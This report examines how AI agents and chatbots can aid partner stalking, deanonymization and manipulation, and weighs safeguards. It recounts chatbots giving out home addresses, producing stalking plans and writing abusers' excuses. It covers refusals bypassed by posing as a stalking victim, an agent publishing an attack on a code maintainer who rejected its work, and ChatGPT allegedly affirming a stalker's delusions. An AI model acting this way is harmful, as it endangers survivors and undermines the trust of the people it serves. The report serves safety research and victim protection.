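The facts most useful to a stalker are about location, and on average 87% of those were correct. This category combines current locations, home addresses and past addresses, so the figure doesn't show how often the agent found where someone lives. But an abuser may not need an exact address. The agent used one volunteer's social media posts to work out a weekly commute between two cities and the location of the family home. No single post had revealed either. The volunteer confirmed that both were right and was deeply shocked.

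Chen and colleagues acknowledge that academics have an unusually large public presence, so the results may be close to an upper limit. The volunteers' results were similar, which suggests that the method also works on other people. However, Chen and colleagues don't describe anyone in either group as hiding from someone.

After the volunteers saw their profiles, the researchers helped them send erasure requests to the original publishers and platforms, which led to the removal of the source pages and copies of them. A survivor could use a similar audit to see what her ex-partner might find, although she would have to trust whoever ran it with the results.

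### What an ex-partner already knows

The attacker in this experiment is a stranger. An ex-partner knows much more than a name and an employer, but none of these studies measured how much that helps, so the comparison between the two is an inference.

An agent searching for a woman with a common name may confuse her with dozens of others. Her ex-husband can rule out most of them because he knows her age, face and profession. He also knows her hobbies and her children's interests, which the family may keep up in a new town. If she has always sung in a choir, a concert programme could list her name and a location.

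An abuser knows his former partner's friends and relatives, who may be easier to find than she is. Even if she closes her own accounts, she can't control what her sister posts. A photo of a birthday lunch might show which town she now lives in, even if nobody mentions her name. An agent could keep checking the public pages of 20 friends and relatives for clues like this.

His knowledge would also help him catch some of the agent's mistakes. A man who was married to someone for ten years will notice if a profile lists the wrong university. But he can't check her new address this way, and that may be the fact he wants most.

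A survivor in hiding may have changed her name, left her job and stopped posting online. The agent in the experiment started with each person's current affiliation and often found people through professional and academic pages. The published success rates could therefore be too high for someone like her, even though her ex-partner knows far more about her than the stranger the researchers imagined.

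### Putting a name to an anonymous account

A survivor who has stopped using her own name online may still post under a pseudonym, for example to ask other survivors about custody. Deanonymization means working out who is behind such an account. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) lists stalkers among the possible attackers and abuse survivors among the people who depend on anonymity.

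The researchers mostly used accounts whose owners had already revealed who they were, to avoid exposing people who wanted to stay anonymous. They collected 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. After removing names, links and other direct identifiers, they gave an agent a summary of each person's posts and let it search the web.

The agent correctly named 226 people, or 67% (its recall). It gave the wrong name for 25 others, so about 90% of the names it gave were right (its precision). It gave no name for the rest. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

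The agent did less well on Reddit. It identified 13 of 25 academics and gave five wrong names. Among 36 people who had discussed their careers, it identified nine and gave one wrong name. The researchers also tried it on partly redacted interviews that Anthropic had published, in which scientists described how they used AI. The agent appears to have identified nine of the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, but there was no answer key, so the researchers had to judge these matches themselves.

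An abuser usually knows who the victim is and wants to find their anonymous account. Lermen and colleagues tested how well language models can do this by taking 987 LinkedIn profiles and looking for the matching accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. The models summarised the profiles, narrowed down the candidates and judged the best match. When the system was set to answer only if it was very confident, so that 99% of its answers were right, it found 45% of the accounts, compared with 0.1% for an older statistical method.

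Another experiment supports the inference that an ex-partner's knowledge would help. The researchers split the film discussions of 9,781 Reddit users into two sets and tried to match each user across the sets, using only the films they had mentioned and their opinions of them. At 90% precision, they matched 3% of people who had mentioned just one film in both sets, but 48% of those who had mentioned at least ten. A former partner knows many of a person's tastes, which would make that person much easier to recognise.

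These results probably overstate the danger to a careful survivor. People who publish a link to their LinkedIn profile aren't trying to hide, and may reveal more in their posts than someone who is hiding. Every LinkedIn profile in the test also had a matching account, whereas an abuser doesn't know whether his ex-wife posts on a particular forum. Lermen and colleagues examined the effect of not knowing whether a match exists, using Reddit comments written at least a year apart. They estimated that even if only one person in 10,000 had a matching account, a version of their system could find about 9% of those who did, and 90% of the matches it made would be correct.

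The researchers doubt that AI providers can prevent deanonymization, because the work breaks down into ordinary tasks. A provider might see separate requests to summarise comments, search profiles and rank the results. People make requests like these for many harmless reasons. The researchers still suggest that providers monitor for misuse and that platforms limit bulk access to posts.

An agent may also identify someone when its user hasn't asked it to. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on anonymised records and other information with overlapping clues. Claude 4.5 linked the record to the right person in 16 of 20 cases when the researchers framed the task as harmless analysis. GPT-5 did so in 19 of 20 when they asked for an identity. In these tests, telling the agents to protect privacy reduced identification but also made them worse at the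 task.

### Asking a chatbot for an address

Typing a name into a chatbot takes none of the skill needed to build a special agent. In December 2025, Dupré's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* reported a test that the outlet Futurism ran on Grok, xAI's chatbot. Futurism entered the names of 33 people who were not public figures, with prompts as short as a name and the word "address".

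When testers asked Grok to find people, it gave a correct, current home address for ten of them, or 30%. It gave an outdated home address for seven and a correct work address for four. In a dozen cases, it returned details of the wrong person. It flatly refused only once. It often added phone numbers, email addresses and the names and addresses of relatives without being asked. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined comparable requests.

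An outdated address is probably useless to an ex-partner, because he may have lived there himself. A survivor who moved last month may also be harder to find than the people in this test, because records take time to update. But a current phone number would be enough for him to start harassing her again.

Sherman tested other chatbots more briefly in January 2026. Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Meta AI all refused to provide "someone's home address", although Sherman hadn't named anyone, so there was no address to give. When Sherman asked where else to look, Gemini named several people-search sites. ChatGPT described the kinds of places where addresses appear, and named ten data brokers when Sherman asked. An ordinary web search would also find such sites, so these answers save an abuser only a little effort.

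Refusals can also be inconsistent. A reporter who tried several chatbots got an old address and phone number from ChatGPT (Gizmodo, 2026). Chen and colleagues found that Gemini's "deep research" feature refused to profile any of the 30 researchers in their study, but the underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, refused only 3% of the time in an agent they built. Instructing the models in that agent not to help profile private people had almost no effect, except that GPT-4o refused 7% of requests at one stage.

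In *AgentDoxx* (2026), models were given 143 anonymised transcripts and told not to identify anyone. When it could search the web, GPT-4.1 Mini, a small model from 2025, still named someone for 135 of them. However, the right person's name appeared in its search results for only 29% of the transcripts, so most of the names it gave were probably wrong.

These tests found that some popular chatbots have disclosed private addresses. Companies change their chatbots often, so results from particular versions don't establish which of today's chatbots would do so.

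Photographs are another source of locations. In *Grok Appears to Have Doxxed Dave Portnoy’s Home Address*, Wilkins describes how Grok appeared to reveal the home address of Portnoy, the founder of a sports media company, after he posted a picture of his front lawn. This is weak evidence that Grok can locate a house from a picture, because Portnoy is famous and Grok may have found his address elsewhere.

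*Doxing via the Lens* (2025) examines address inference from photographs more systematically. Its list of useful clues includes house numbers and shop signs, but also roof shape, balcony style and brick colour, so cropping out the house number may not be enough to protect someone. An image file can also contain hidden data, including where the photo was taken. Of the 49 images that Chen and colleagues' agent collected in one run, seven still had hidden data, and at least some of those seven included the location.

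### An illustration: one search a week

Chen and colleagues report that a full profile using Gemini 2.5 Pro costs at most $3. At that rate, a man who had an agent search for his ex-wife every week for a year would spend at most $156.

Doing the same number of searches by hand would take him almost 16 hours if he worked at the PhD students' pace. Hiring someone to do them at an assumed rate of $100 an hour would cost about $1,600. The agent would cost about a tenth as much and collect far more information in each search.

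The agent might save him nothing compared with a people-search site that charges a few dollars. But it can also read social media, compare sources and detect what has changed since the previous week. Most weekly searches would probably find nothing new. If his ex-wife's name appeared on a new employer's website in March, though, he could learn about it within days, whereas a man searching by hand might have given up in January.

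The $156 doesn't include the work of building the agent, which Chen and colleagues had already done, and it is based on him paying separately for a full profile each time. If he already subscribes to a general-purpose agent, an extra search may cost him nothing. Searching only for changes should also take less computing. The models in the experiment are well over a year old, and current ones can probably do the same work better or more cheaply.

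The largest omission is the harm that mistakes would do to other people. Someone with the same name as the survivor could receive threats meant for her. Many ordinary chatbots did much worse than the researchers' agent. When Chen and colleagues tested five models with web search and extended reasoning, only GPT-4o got more than 10% of its facts right. Gizmodo reports that a software developer in Israel began getting customer-service calls after Gemini gave out his number, and an abuser could similarly call or visit the wrong person.

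If an abuser has an agent search for his ex-wife every week, any of the 52 searches in a year could give him a false lead to act on. For example, she may have rented a flat for three months after leaving him and then moved again. If the agent finds the flat in an old record and presents it as her current address, he may turn up at the home of strangers.

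## What can an agent do with messages, and what have real cases shown?

An abuser who has lost access to his former partner's phone and accounts can still message her, her family or her employer. A chatbot can write these messages for him. An AI agent connected to an email or messaging account could also send them, read the replies and decide what to send next.

| Use of messages | What a chatbot can do | What an agent could add |
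|---|---|---|
| Harassing the target at volume | Write many different messages | Send them all day without the abuser's attention |
| Impersonating the target or someone else | Imitate a person's style and background | Answer replies from an account the abuser can use |
| Contacting her family or employer | Write a convincing accusation | Look up the contacts and write to each one |
| Manipulating her over weeks or months | Draft the next message when asked | Remember her replies and follow up on a schedule |

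An abuser doesn't strictly need an agent for any of these uses. Abusers in the New York interviews sent hundreds of texts a day without one, and apps that send the same text repeatedly have existed for years. An abuser may need only one convincing letter to damage a woman's reputation at work, and he can send it himself after a chatbot writes it.

Impersonation takes more effort because someone has to answer the people who reply. An automation recipe can email a target's contacts in her name, but it can't hold a conversation. *Invisible No More* (McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues, 2026), a report from Durham and Swansea universities on chatbots and violence against women, describes a US case in which chatbots held the conversations. A former friend of the victim created chatbots that posed as her and invited men to her home for sex. He gave one chatbot her employment history, her husband's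 name and workplace, and the date her mother died, so that it could mention them. Strangers began pulling into her driveway. A court convicted him of stalking and harassment.

Abusers in the New York study had done much the same with fake sex adverts, but the chatbots could also persuade each stranger who wrote to them. The chatbots apparently had no tools and did not choose whom to approach, so they were not agents.

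An agent would probably help an abuser most with sustained manipulation, which depends on remembering what upsets or reassures someone and choosing when to write. He can do this himself, but an agent could keep it going when he is busy or loses interest.

### Asking an agent to manipulate someone

In *Agentic Relationship Harm*, Tan, Igarashi and Echizen (2026) tested whether an agent would help with harmful relational manipulation, which they define as requests for an agent to support conduct that may manipulate or exploit another person. The agent's help becomes "agentic relationship harm" when it turns such manipulation into practical steps that exploit the other person's vulnerability, the power of persuasion or an imbalance of power. The definition covers romance scams and false identities as well as abusive partners.

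The benchmark has 110 prompts, half from would-be manipulators and half from possible victims. The manipulators' requests range from direct emotional pressure to multi-stage plans involving secrecy, isolation and repeated follow-up. One manipulator wants to keep someone "emotionally hooked" through repeated messages. One possible victim asks how to set limits with a person who expects immediate replies. Because the benchmark includes such prompts, an agent can't do well by refusing every question about a difficult relationship.

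The researchers tested only one agent, OpenClaw, which people can run on their own computers. It used Llama 3.2, a small model from 2024, with simulated tools and no internet access. The researchers used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to grade the answers. By its grading, the agent helped with 38 of the 55 manipulative requests (69%), and with 33 (60%) when the researchers added a general instruction to behave safely. The agent gave a harmful answer to only one of the 55 victims.

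GPT-5.4 also judged the answers, and the paper reports that it found harmful help in 36% of those given to manipulators, or 18% with the safety instruction. But the percentages in that part of the table fit 110 prompts, not 55, so they probably cover the victims' prompts too. If so, GPT-5.4 found about 40 harmful answers in all, almost the same as GPT-4o-mini's 39. Their results would then differ mainly on the safety instruction, which halved the number of harmful answers by GPT-5.4's count but barely reduced it by GPT-4o-mini's.

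People found the answers hard to judge too. Three annotators labelled 60 of them. Their agreement was 0.90 on whether the agent had refused but only 0.49 on whether it had helped with manipulation, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

These rates don't apply to the leading commercial agents, which use much stronger models with more safety training. They still matter because an abuser can choose which model to use. If he runs one on his own computer, no company can monitor his requests or close his account.

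### Harm spread over many steps

Suppose a man asks his agent to remember that his ex-wife feels guilty about moving the children to a new school. A week later, he asks it for a friendly message about their son's football match. He then tells it to write again every Sunday evening if she hasn't replied, and eventually to suggest that the children would be happier if she came home. To detect the pressure on her, a filter would have to examine the note, the friendly message, the reminder and the plea together instead of checking each output separately.

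McGlynn and colleagues describe the same problem with stalking, where a request about someone's workplace or routine may be harmless on its own. Some companies may not check even individual messages. A technology worker told the researchers that his company treats what users type as private and scans it only for child sexual abuse material.

Tan and colleagues built a filter, called a gate, to catch manipulation that a general safety instruction misses. A judge model gives each answer two scores from 0 to 3, one for harmful help and one for how far it supports a manipulative workflow. The gate replaces the answer with a refusal if either score is 2 or higher, or if the judge detects a high-risk tactic such as convincing someone that nobody else understands them.

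With the gate in place, GPT-4o-mini rated no answers as harmful, partly because the gate used GPT-4o-mini's own scores to decide what to block. GPT-5.4 also rated none as harmful, which is stronger evidence. In the main test, the gate was also given information about which prompts came from manipulators. Without that information, it blocked 38 answers to manipulators and one to a victim, who had asked whether it was manipulative for a chat partner to claim that nobody else understood them. A gate that often made this mistake would withhold advice from the people who most need it.

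The gate doesn't solve the problem of harm spread over many steps, because it checks only the text of each answer. The researchers left checks on an agent's memory, tool use and outgoing messages for future work.

One experiment tested 40 short conversations. The agent helped 6 of the 20 manipulators without the gate and none with it. Even without the gate, the agent helped less often than it did with single prompts, so this experiment doesn't show that agents are more likely to help when a request develops gradually. The argument for checking whole workflows is based on how manipulation works, and nobody has yet measured how much harm the usual filters miss.

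### A would-be stalker's questions

Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity with a specialist technology team, has tested chatbots with questions a stalker might ask. Emma Pickering of Refuge told McGlynn and colleagues that testers asked how to stalk someone without the person knowing, and how to post harmful messages that nobody could trace. Chatbots answered and also suggested other ways to avoid detection. One recommended a forum where the user could find like-minded people to help. An abuser who followed that suggestion could end up on a forum where members encourage each other to escalate.

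Some chatbots had better safeguards and refused direct requests. A tester could still get similar information from them by claiming to be at risk of stalking and asking for a safety plan, because the chatbot would explain what the stalker might do. It is hard to block these answers without also failing real targets, who need to know what to look for. Pickering did not report a failure rate or name the chatbots, so the tests show that chatbots could give such answers by January 2026, but not how often they did.

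Other tests in the report had similar results. When investigators asked Grok how a stalker would typically pursue an ex, it produced a step-by-step plan that ended in physical violence. UNESCO found that a chatbot refused to write abusive messages, but gave examples when the tester asked what a person should not write. The chatbot also explained how to automate sending harassing messages on social media, although the user would still have had to set up the automation.

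The report says much less about agents. McGlynn and colleagues warn that an agent could gather information about a target, run a harassment campaign and take coercive action without a person ordering each step. Their only example comes from a software project and did not involve partner abuse. After a maintainer rejected an agent's code, the agent reportedly searched the web for personal information about him and published a blog post attacking his reputation to pressure him.

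McGlynn and colleagues reviewed more than 2,300 studies and found only 12 that addressed chatbots and violence against women. Half of those were about the companion app Replika.

### Writing the abuser's excuses

Many abusers justify what they do, for example by describing surveillance as care or claiming the target provoked them. These excuses can discourage the target from seeking help and may also persuade other people. In the New York study, abusers told new girlfriends false stories about the target to get them to harass her.

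Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026), in *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, tested whether chatbots would write such excuses. In December 2025, they sent each of six systems 1,600 prompts. A typical prompt asked for a short message telling a woman why it was justified to track, harass or threaten her, or to misuse her intimate images. The prompts varied the man's relationship to her, whether she had ever consented and how strongly she had objected.

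| System | Share of prompts refused |
|---|---|
| Mistral Small 2512 | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.2% |
| Qwen 3 Next 80B | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.9% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 91.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.6% |

ChatGPT and Claude were much less likely to refuse when the woman was the man's partner. The researchers wrote 300 pairs of prompts that were identical except for a phrase such as "my wife" or "a stranger". ChatGPT complied 4.4 times as often with the partner version, and Claude 10.8 times as often. The researchers deliberately chose many scenarios in which the systems had already complied, so these ratios are not typical of all requests. The difference also appeared in the full set of prompts, where Claude complied with 30 of 320 requests about a wife or live-in partner and one of 320 about a stranger.

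Of Claude's 54 failures, 37 involved tracking or monitoring. In 43 of the 54, Claude included a warning with the excuse, but an abuser could delete the warning before sending the text to his wife.

All six systems refused almost everything when the researchers began the prompt by mentioning an EU law on violence against women. Criticising an answer afterwards worked only within the same conversation. The systems acknowledged the harm, but ChatGPT and Claude both complied again at least 96% of the time when the researchers sent them the same prompts in a new conversation.

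These prompts openly described non-consensual behaviour, which an abuser might not do. A man who believes he has been wronged is more likely to list his wife's faults and ask for help explaining his side. Chatbots might refuse such a request less often than these figures suggest, and they would have no way to check his story. The study also didn't test whether the excuses would convince anyone. Companies have since released newer models, so the rates may have changed.

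### Doe v. OpenAI

Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026), filed in San Francisco in April 2026, gives a detailed account of how an ex-partner might use a chatbot's writing. The plaintiff, who is suing OpenAI as Jane Doe, alleges that her ex-boyfriend, a 53-year-old entrepreneur, became delusional while using GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. She alleges that when she urged him to see a mental health professional, he replied that ChatGPT had rated him "a level 10 in sanity".

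Doe alleges that he also used ChatGPT to produce dozens of reports that looked like psychological assessments of her. One gave him a "Final Integrity Score" of 96% and her 26%. Others mentioned a clinical citation style that doesn't exist. According to Doe, he sent one of these assessments to her family, friends, managers and business associates, and to his own family.

A woman's colleagues might dismiss an angry email from her ex-boyfriend, but a long report with scores and headings could make them wonder whether some of it was true. The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner's delusions* quotes Doe as arguing that the volume and speed of these documents made the harassment "far more difficult to contain".

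Doe alleges that OpenAI had several warnings:

- **28 August 2025:** OpenAI's automated safety system flagged the man's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, and the company deactivated it. OpenAI rejected his appeal the same day.
- **29 August:** A human reviewer decided that this had been a mistake. OpenAI restored the account and apologised to him.
- **Over the next few days:** He emailed OpenAI's safety team several times, and one email linked to a ChatGPT report that identified Doe by her full name.
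- **13 November:** Doe reported him to OpenAI as her stalker and asked the company to ban him permanently. OpenAI's support team replied the next day that her report was "extremely serious and troubling", but she heard nothing more.

She alleges that he then threatened her in voicemails, texted her "Who is going to kill you?" and used ChatGPT to encode a death threat, which he sent to her and her family. Police arrested him in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him with four felonies covering bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him unfit to stand trial and ordered him into a mental health facility. In April, it ordered his release because the state had taken too long to move him there.

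Doe had not seen his chat logs when she sued. Her lawyers relied on reports he had sent her, his descriptions of his chats, and emails to OpenAI that he had copied her on. These are good evidence that the reports existed and that OpenAI restored the account, but weaker evidence of what ChatGPT told him in private or how much it changed his behaviour.

At least one allegation also goes further than the evidence described in the complaint. Doe's lawyers claim that the account contained a conversation called "Violence list expansion" when the reviewer restored the account. But they know of that title from a screenshot that the man sent Doe almost four weeks later, so the conversation may have taken place after the review. Another title, "Fetal suffocation calculation", may be less violent than it sounds. The law professor Eugene Volokh guesses in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI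 to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026) that it refers to the man's theory that sleep apnea in pregnant women harms the fetus.

On 13 April, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account suspended until a hearing on 6 May and to give the chat logs to Doe's lawyers by 17 April. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that OpenAI had suspended the account on 8 April, the day before Doe sued. She had also asked OpenAI to prevent the man from opening new accounts and to notify her if he tried to use ChatGPT. According to The Decoder, OpenAI did not agree to those requests.

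OpenAI argued that a court order banning a man from ChatGPT could violate his right to free speech. Volokh shares the concern, especially because the man was not a party to the case and had no chance to object. But Volokh notes that OpenAI could close the account voluntarily without raising this problem.

The order was temporary and did not decide whether Doe's allegations were true. It appears to be the latest publicly reported ruling in the case, and the outcome of the May hearing is unclear.

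### A prosecution and a newer lawsuit

In December 2025, US prosecutors also indicted Brett Dadig, a 31-year-old from Pennsylvania, for stalking at least 11 women in several states. Harrison Dupré, in *Woman Sues OpenAI, Saying ChatGPT Unleashed a Vicious Stalker Against Her*, reports that ChatGPT reinforced his violent and misogynistic delusions. Harrison Dupré does not describe the women as his partners, so the case may not involve partner abuse.

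An indictment does not establish guilt. McGlynn and colleagues mention a man "convicted of stalking many women" whose delusions ChatGPT had affirmed. Both accounts cite Rolling Stone and may refer to the same man. But Harrison Dupré's article mentions only the indictment, even though it was written in April 2026, a month after McGlynn and colleagues published. A conviction would establish that the man stalked women, but not necessarily that ChatGPT caused him to do so.

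Harrison Dupré also reports that Futurism has identified at least ten cases in which a chatbot fed someone's fixation on another person. Some of these led to domestic abuse, harassment or stalking. Journalists found these cases by looking for them, so the number doesn't show how common the problem is.

In a newer lawsuit, filed in November 2026 against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, James Gates alleges that ChatGPT helped his estranged wife plan his murder. Hindustan Times' *'She didn’t act alone'* (2026) reports that he survived an alleged poisoning in 2025. According to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, he alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his wife's false belief that he was abusive, then wrote her a "personalized plan" for killing him.

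Gates's suit also shows how hard it is to judge a relationship from one person's account. A chatbot should take a woman seriously if she says her husband abuses her, but it usually can't tell whether she is right. It can still help her find safety while refusing to help her hurt him.

### Who sent the messages?

In these cases, the AI systems mostly encouraged people and wrote documents or plans. Doe alleges that her ex-boyfriend sent the reports himself, and he also left the voicemails himself. Dadig's case, as Harrison Dupré describes it, involves encouragement. The chatbots that posed as a woman and invited strangers to her home acted more independently, but a person had created them, chosen the victim and supplied her details. None of the reported partner-abuse cases involves an agent that chose whom to contact and sent messages by itself.

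This is only weak evidence that abusers aren't using agents in this way. Doe's ex-boyfriend allegedly carried out his campaign in 2025, before agents that could work in someone's email were as widely available as they are now. Abuse can also take months or years to lead to a court case. And if an agent sends an email from a man's own account, the recipient may have no way to tell that he didn't write and send it himself. Investigators would probably need records from his device or the company that runs the agent.

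Doe's allegations also suggest that an abuser can do a lot of damage with a chatbot alone. An agent would mainly save him the work of finding the victim's contacts, adapting a report for each one and answering their replies. Confirmation requests like Spark's would do little to stop him, because he could approve each message.

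## Which safeguards for agents does this record support?

Researchers have barely tested safeguards against people who use AI agents to abuse a partner. Tan and colleagues' gate checks what an agent writes, but not what it reads or sends. The best evidence therefore comes from similar measures that companies and regulators have tried with apps, trackers and accounts.

| Safeguard for agents | Nearest precedent | What happened |
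|---|---|---|
| Refusing requests | Google Play's blocks on searches about tracking a partner | Small changes to a blocked search brought the results back |
| Notifying the person affected | Unwanted-tracking alerts | Phones detected hidden tags, but often after half an hour or more |
| Asking permission for each task | Android's permission requests | Abusers approved the requests themselves |
| Showing logs and connected agents | Lists of devices signed in to an account | Some survivors found an abuser's access, but others couldn't interpret the lists |
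| Disconnecting agents quickly | Apple's Safety Check | Its effect on survivors' safety is unknown |
| Closing accounts | Bans on stalkerware sellers | A similar app with ties to one banned company was running within a year |
| Testing before release | Researchers' tests of automation apps | They found serious gaps, but years after the apps came out |

### What the main providers forbid

The companies behind the best-known agents already forbid partner surveillance. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* for its Claude models bans tracking people's location, movements, online activity or communications without their consent. (The policy tracker ConductAtlas gives its effective date as 12 November 2026.) The ban also covers analysing data collected earlier, so it would apply to an agent that looks for patterns in a month of location records. Anthropic also forbids locating or unmasking pseudonymous people,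 or compiling dossiers on anyone, to harass or surveil them. It allows tracking that people have agreed to.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibit harassment and attempts to monitor or profile people's private information without their authorisation. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans content that tracks or monitors people without their consent.

Consent is the right test, but a provider has no reliable way to check it. Some of the policy wording could also give abusers an excuse. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, a list of examples, forbids monitoring people "without notification or consent". A husband might take this to mean that telling his wife about the agent is enough, although the main policy requires her consent. The main policy also bans tools that monitor a device without permission from "the system owner", who may be the abuser.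 The rule on tracking people still applies in that case, because it requires the consent of the person being tracked, whoever owns the phone.

These policies restrict what customers may do, but a model may still carry out a prohibited request. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, required them to refuse requests for private information about people, even if it was available online. A model could give out a mayor's office number, for example, but not her personal mobile number.

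OpenAI replaced that version in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that the highest-ranking rules now aim more at preventing the exposure of private information and less at preventing physical harm. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad change. In partner abuse the two are hard to separate, because a woman whose ex-husband learns her new address may be in physical danger. Under the new version, models also must not get around a restriction by delegating, which matters if an agent can pass parts of a people search to other agents. But OpenAI acknowledges that the models people use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out.

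The 2025 version was weaker on surveillance than on people search. It told models to help with certain requests to summarise or analyse text the user supplied, and to assume the user had the right to supply it. OpenAI reasoned that someone who already has the text gains little from a new version of it. That is often true, but a summary would help a man who has copied a year of his wife's messages and doesn't want to read them all. It could tell him about an appointment he would otherwise have missed.

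### Three people with the same request

Suppose someone asks an agent for the current address of Mark Ellis, who is about 40 and used to live in Leeds. The request might come from a mother whose 15-year-old daughter has been visiting him. It might come from his ex-wife, who left because he beat her and wants to avoid renting a flat near his. Or it might come from an abuser whose own ex-wife has moved in with Ellis.

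The abuser, the mother and the survivor could all type the same words, and the agent could ask why they want the address. But the abuser could give the same reason as the survivor, much as Refuge's tester got information about stalking by claiming to be at risk. The agent could instead refuse to give anyone the address and suggest another route. The mother could go to the police, and the survivor could ask an advocate or a lawyer. Refusing everyone would mean a longer wait for both of them, and some survivors have good reasons to avoid the police.

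Abusive requests are probably also rare, so most of the requests a filter flags can be harmless. Suppose a provider receives 1,000,000 people-search requests, 1,000 of them abusive, and its filter catches 90% of the abusive requests and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The filter would catch 900 abusive requests and miss 100, but it would also flag 49,950 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct.

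These numbers are invented, but the problem doesn't depend on the exact figures. If the filter wrongly flagged only 0.5% of harmless requests, about 85% of its flags would still be wrong.

The provider's response to a flag therefore matters as much as the filter's accuracy. If the provider closed every flagged account, it would shut out about 55 innocent people for each abuser. If employees spent five minutes on each flag, they would need more than 4,200 hours. But if the agent only withheld a home address when a request was flagged, most people wrongly flagged would lose very little.

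Google Play could judge only a few search words, but an agent's provider can also see the task. An instruction to check a named woman's location every morning and report anything unusual is more suspicious than a single search, even if it is politely worded. But a survivor might make a similar request for her own safety, such as a weekly check on whether her abuser has moved closer.

Refusals also depend on more than the model, as Chen and colleagues found with Gemini, so a company that tests only its chatbot could miss what its agent will do.

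The evidence supports agents refusing, by default, requests for private home addresses and for continuing surveillance of a named private person who hasn't agreed to it. These refusals would mainly slow abusers down, because people-search sites will still sell an address. Refusing continuing surveillance is probably more useful, because the attention an agent can give to it is harder to buy elsewhere.

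### What an agent could show, and to whom

The monitoring app runs on the target's phone, so its permanent icon appears there. A tracker alert appears because her phone can detect the tag's signal, no matter who owns the tag.

An agent on her own phone could show an icon. It should name the task as well as the agent, because she would learn much less from "Gemini is working" than from "Gemini is summarising your email for a task created on Sunday". But an agent on her husband's laptop or a company's servers doesn't broadcast anything that her phone could detect.

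In that case, the service that holds her data can best warn her. If she shares her location with her husband, the location service could show her how often his account has looked it up and whether an agent made those requests. She may have agreed to share her location so that he could see when she was on her way home. If she learned that an agent had checked it 144 times yesterday, she would know that he was using it for something else.

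This would work only if the service could recognise the agent. An agent that connects through an official link can identify itself, but one that signs in with a password may look like an ordinary browser. Agents increasingly do both. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced on 2 December 2026 that ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide could use dots, assistants that keep working between chats. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) reports that, from the same day, a dot could use a browser on OpenAI's computers to sign in to supported websites with the user's saved logins.

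Agent companies could agree on a common way for agents to identify themselves, as Apple and Google did for Bluetooth trackers. But the work on trackers has taken years, some brands still go undetected, and people can alter a tag so that it no longer follows the rules. An abuser who runs his own agent could similarly leave out the identification.

Notices would also have to be rare enough for people to read them. Suppose a woman emails 30 people a day, and each of them has a harmless assistant that sorts their inbox. If she received a notice every time an agent read one of her messages, she would soon ignore them all. It would make more sense to notify her only when an agent has continuing access to her location or starts reading her own account.

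Where the notice appears also matters. If an agent is reading a victim's email, the abuser may see an emailed notice before she does. Delano and colleagues suggest letting people read tracker alerts on another device, and the same option would make sense for notices about agents.

### Permission for each task

Agents already ask for permission before some actions. Xcelcor reports that a dot can ask before it opens each new website, and that the user must do the most sensitive steps, such as changing a password. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes a separate check before a dot acts. These measures can protect a user from an agent's mistakes, but they don't protect a partner the user is watching through the agent, because the user will approve the requests.

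The comparison with Android permissions is therefore very close when the abuser runs the agent. It is weaker when he secretly sets up a task on the target's own account, because she may have the phone when the next request appears. At present, though, she might not see a request for a long time. According to Xcelcor, a dot that has signed in to a website stays signed in until the session expires. Some ChatGPT tasks can also start whenever a new Gmail message arrives, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026).

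An agent could ask again the day after someone creates a task like this, and then once a month. It would have to explain in plain words what the task reads and where the results go. Like the delayed request that Jadhav and colleagues suggest for Android, this would work best against an abuser who had access to the phone only once.

### Logs that help her more than him

A survivor or a tech clinic needs to know which agents can access an account, what each one has read, and who told it to read that. The lists of signed-in devices that Daffalla and colleagues studied were hard to interpret, and an abuser could falsify them. An agent's entry in such a list should therefore identify the account that controls it, and the person using the agent shouldn't be able to edit that information.

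The log should also record when the agent reads data, because a log that lists only sent messages and changed settings would look empty after months of surveillance. Zhang and colleagues recommend four weeks of records for automation apps, and the same period would suit agents.

If the log lists the subject line of every email an agent has read, though, an abuser who signs in gets an index of the victim's correspondence. The log could instead record only that a particular agent read 12 emails on Tuesday. That would be enough for her to discover the agent, and a clinic could help her request more detail if she needed evidence.

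OpenAI's dots have an Activity view that shows the steps of each task, but Xcelcor quotes OpenAI as saying that users can't currently view or delete a dot's individual memories. If the dot belongs to the abuser, the target has even less control, because she can cut off its access to her email but can't delete any information it has already saved from her messages.

### Disconnecting without setting off an alarm

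The person who runs a dot can disconnect a password manager, sign the dot out of a website, pause it or delete it. These controls are all in that person's account, so the target has to disconnect the dot from her own account by removing its access, signing out every device and changing the password.

Agents could make cutting off an abuser's access more dangerous, because the abuser may notice sooner. A man who reads his ex-wife's email at weekends might not discover until Saturday that she changed the password on Monday. If his agent sends him a summary of her email every morning, he will know on Tuesday that something is wrong. Safety planning therefore has to take the agent's schedule into account.

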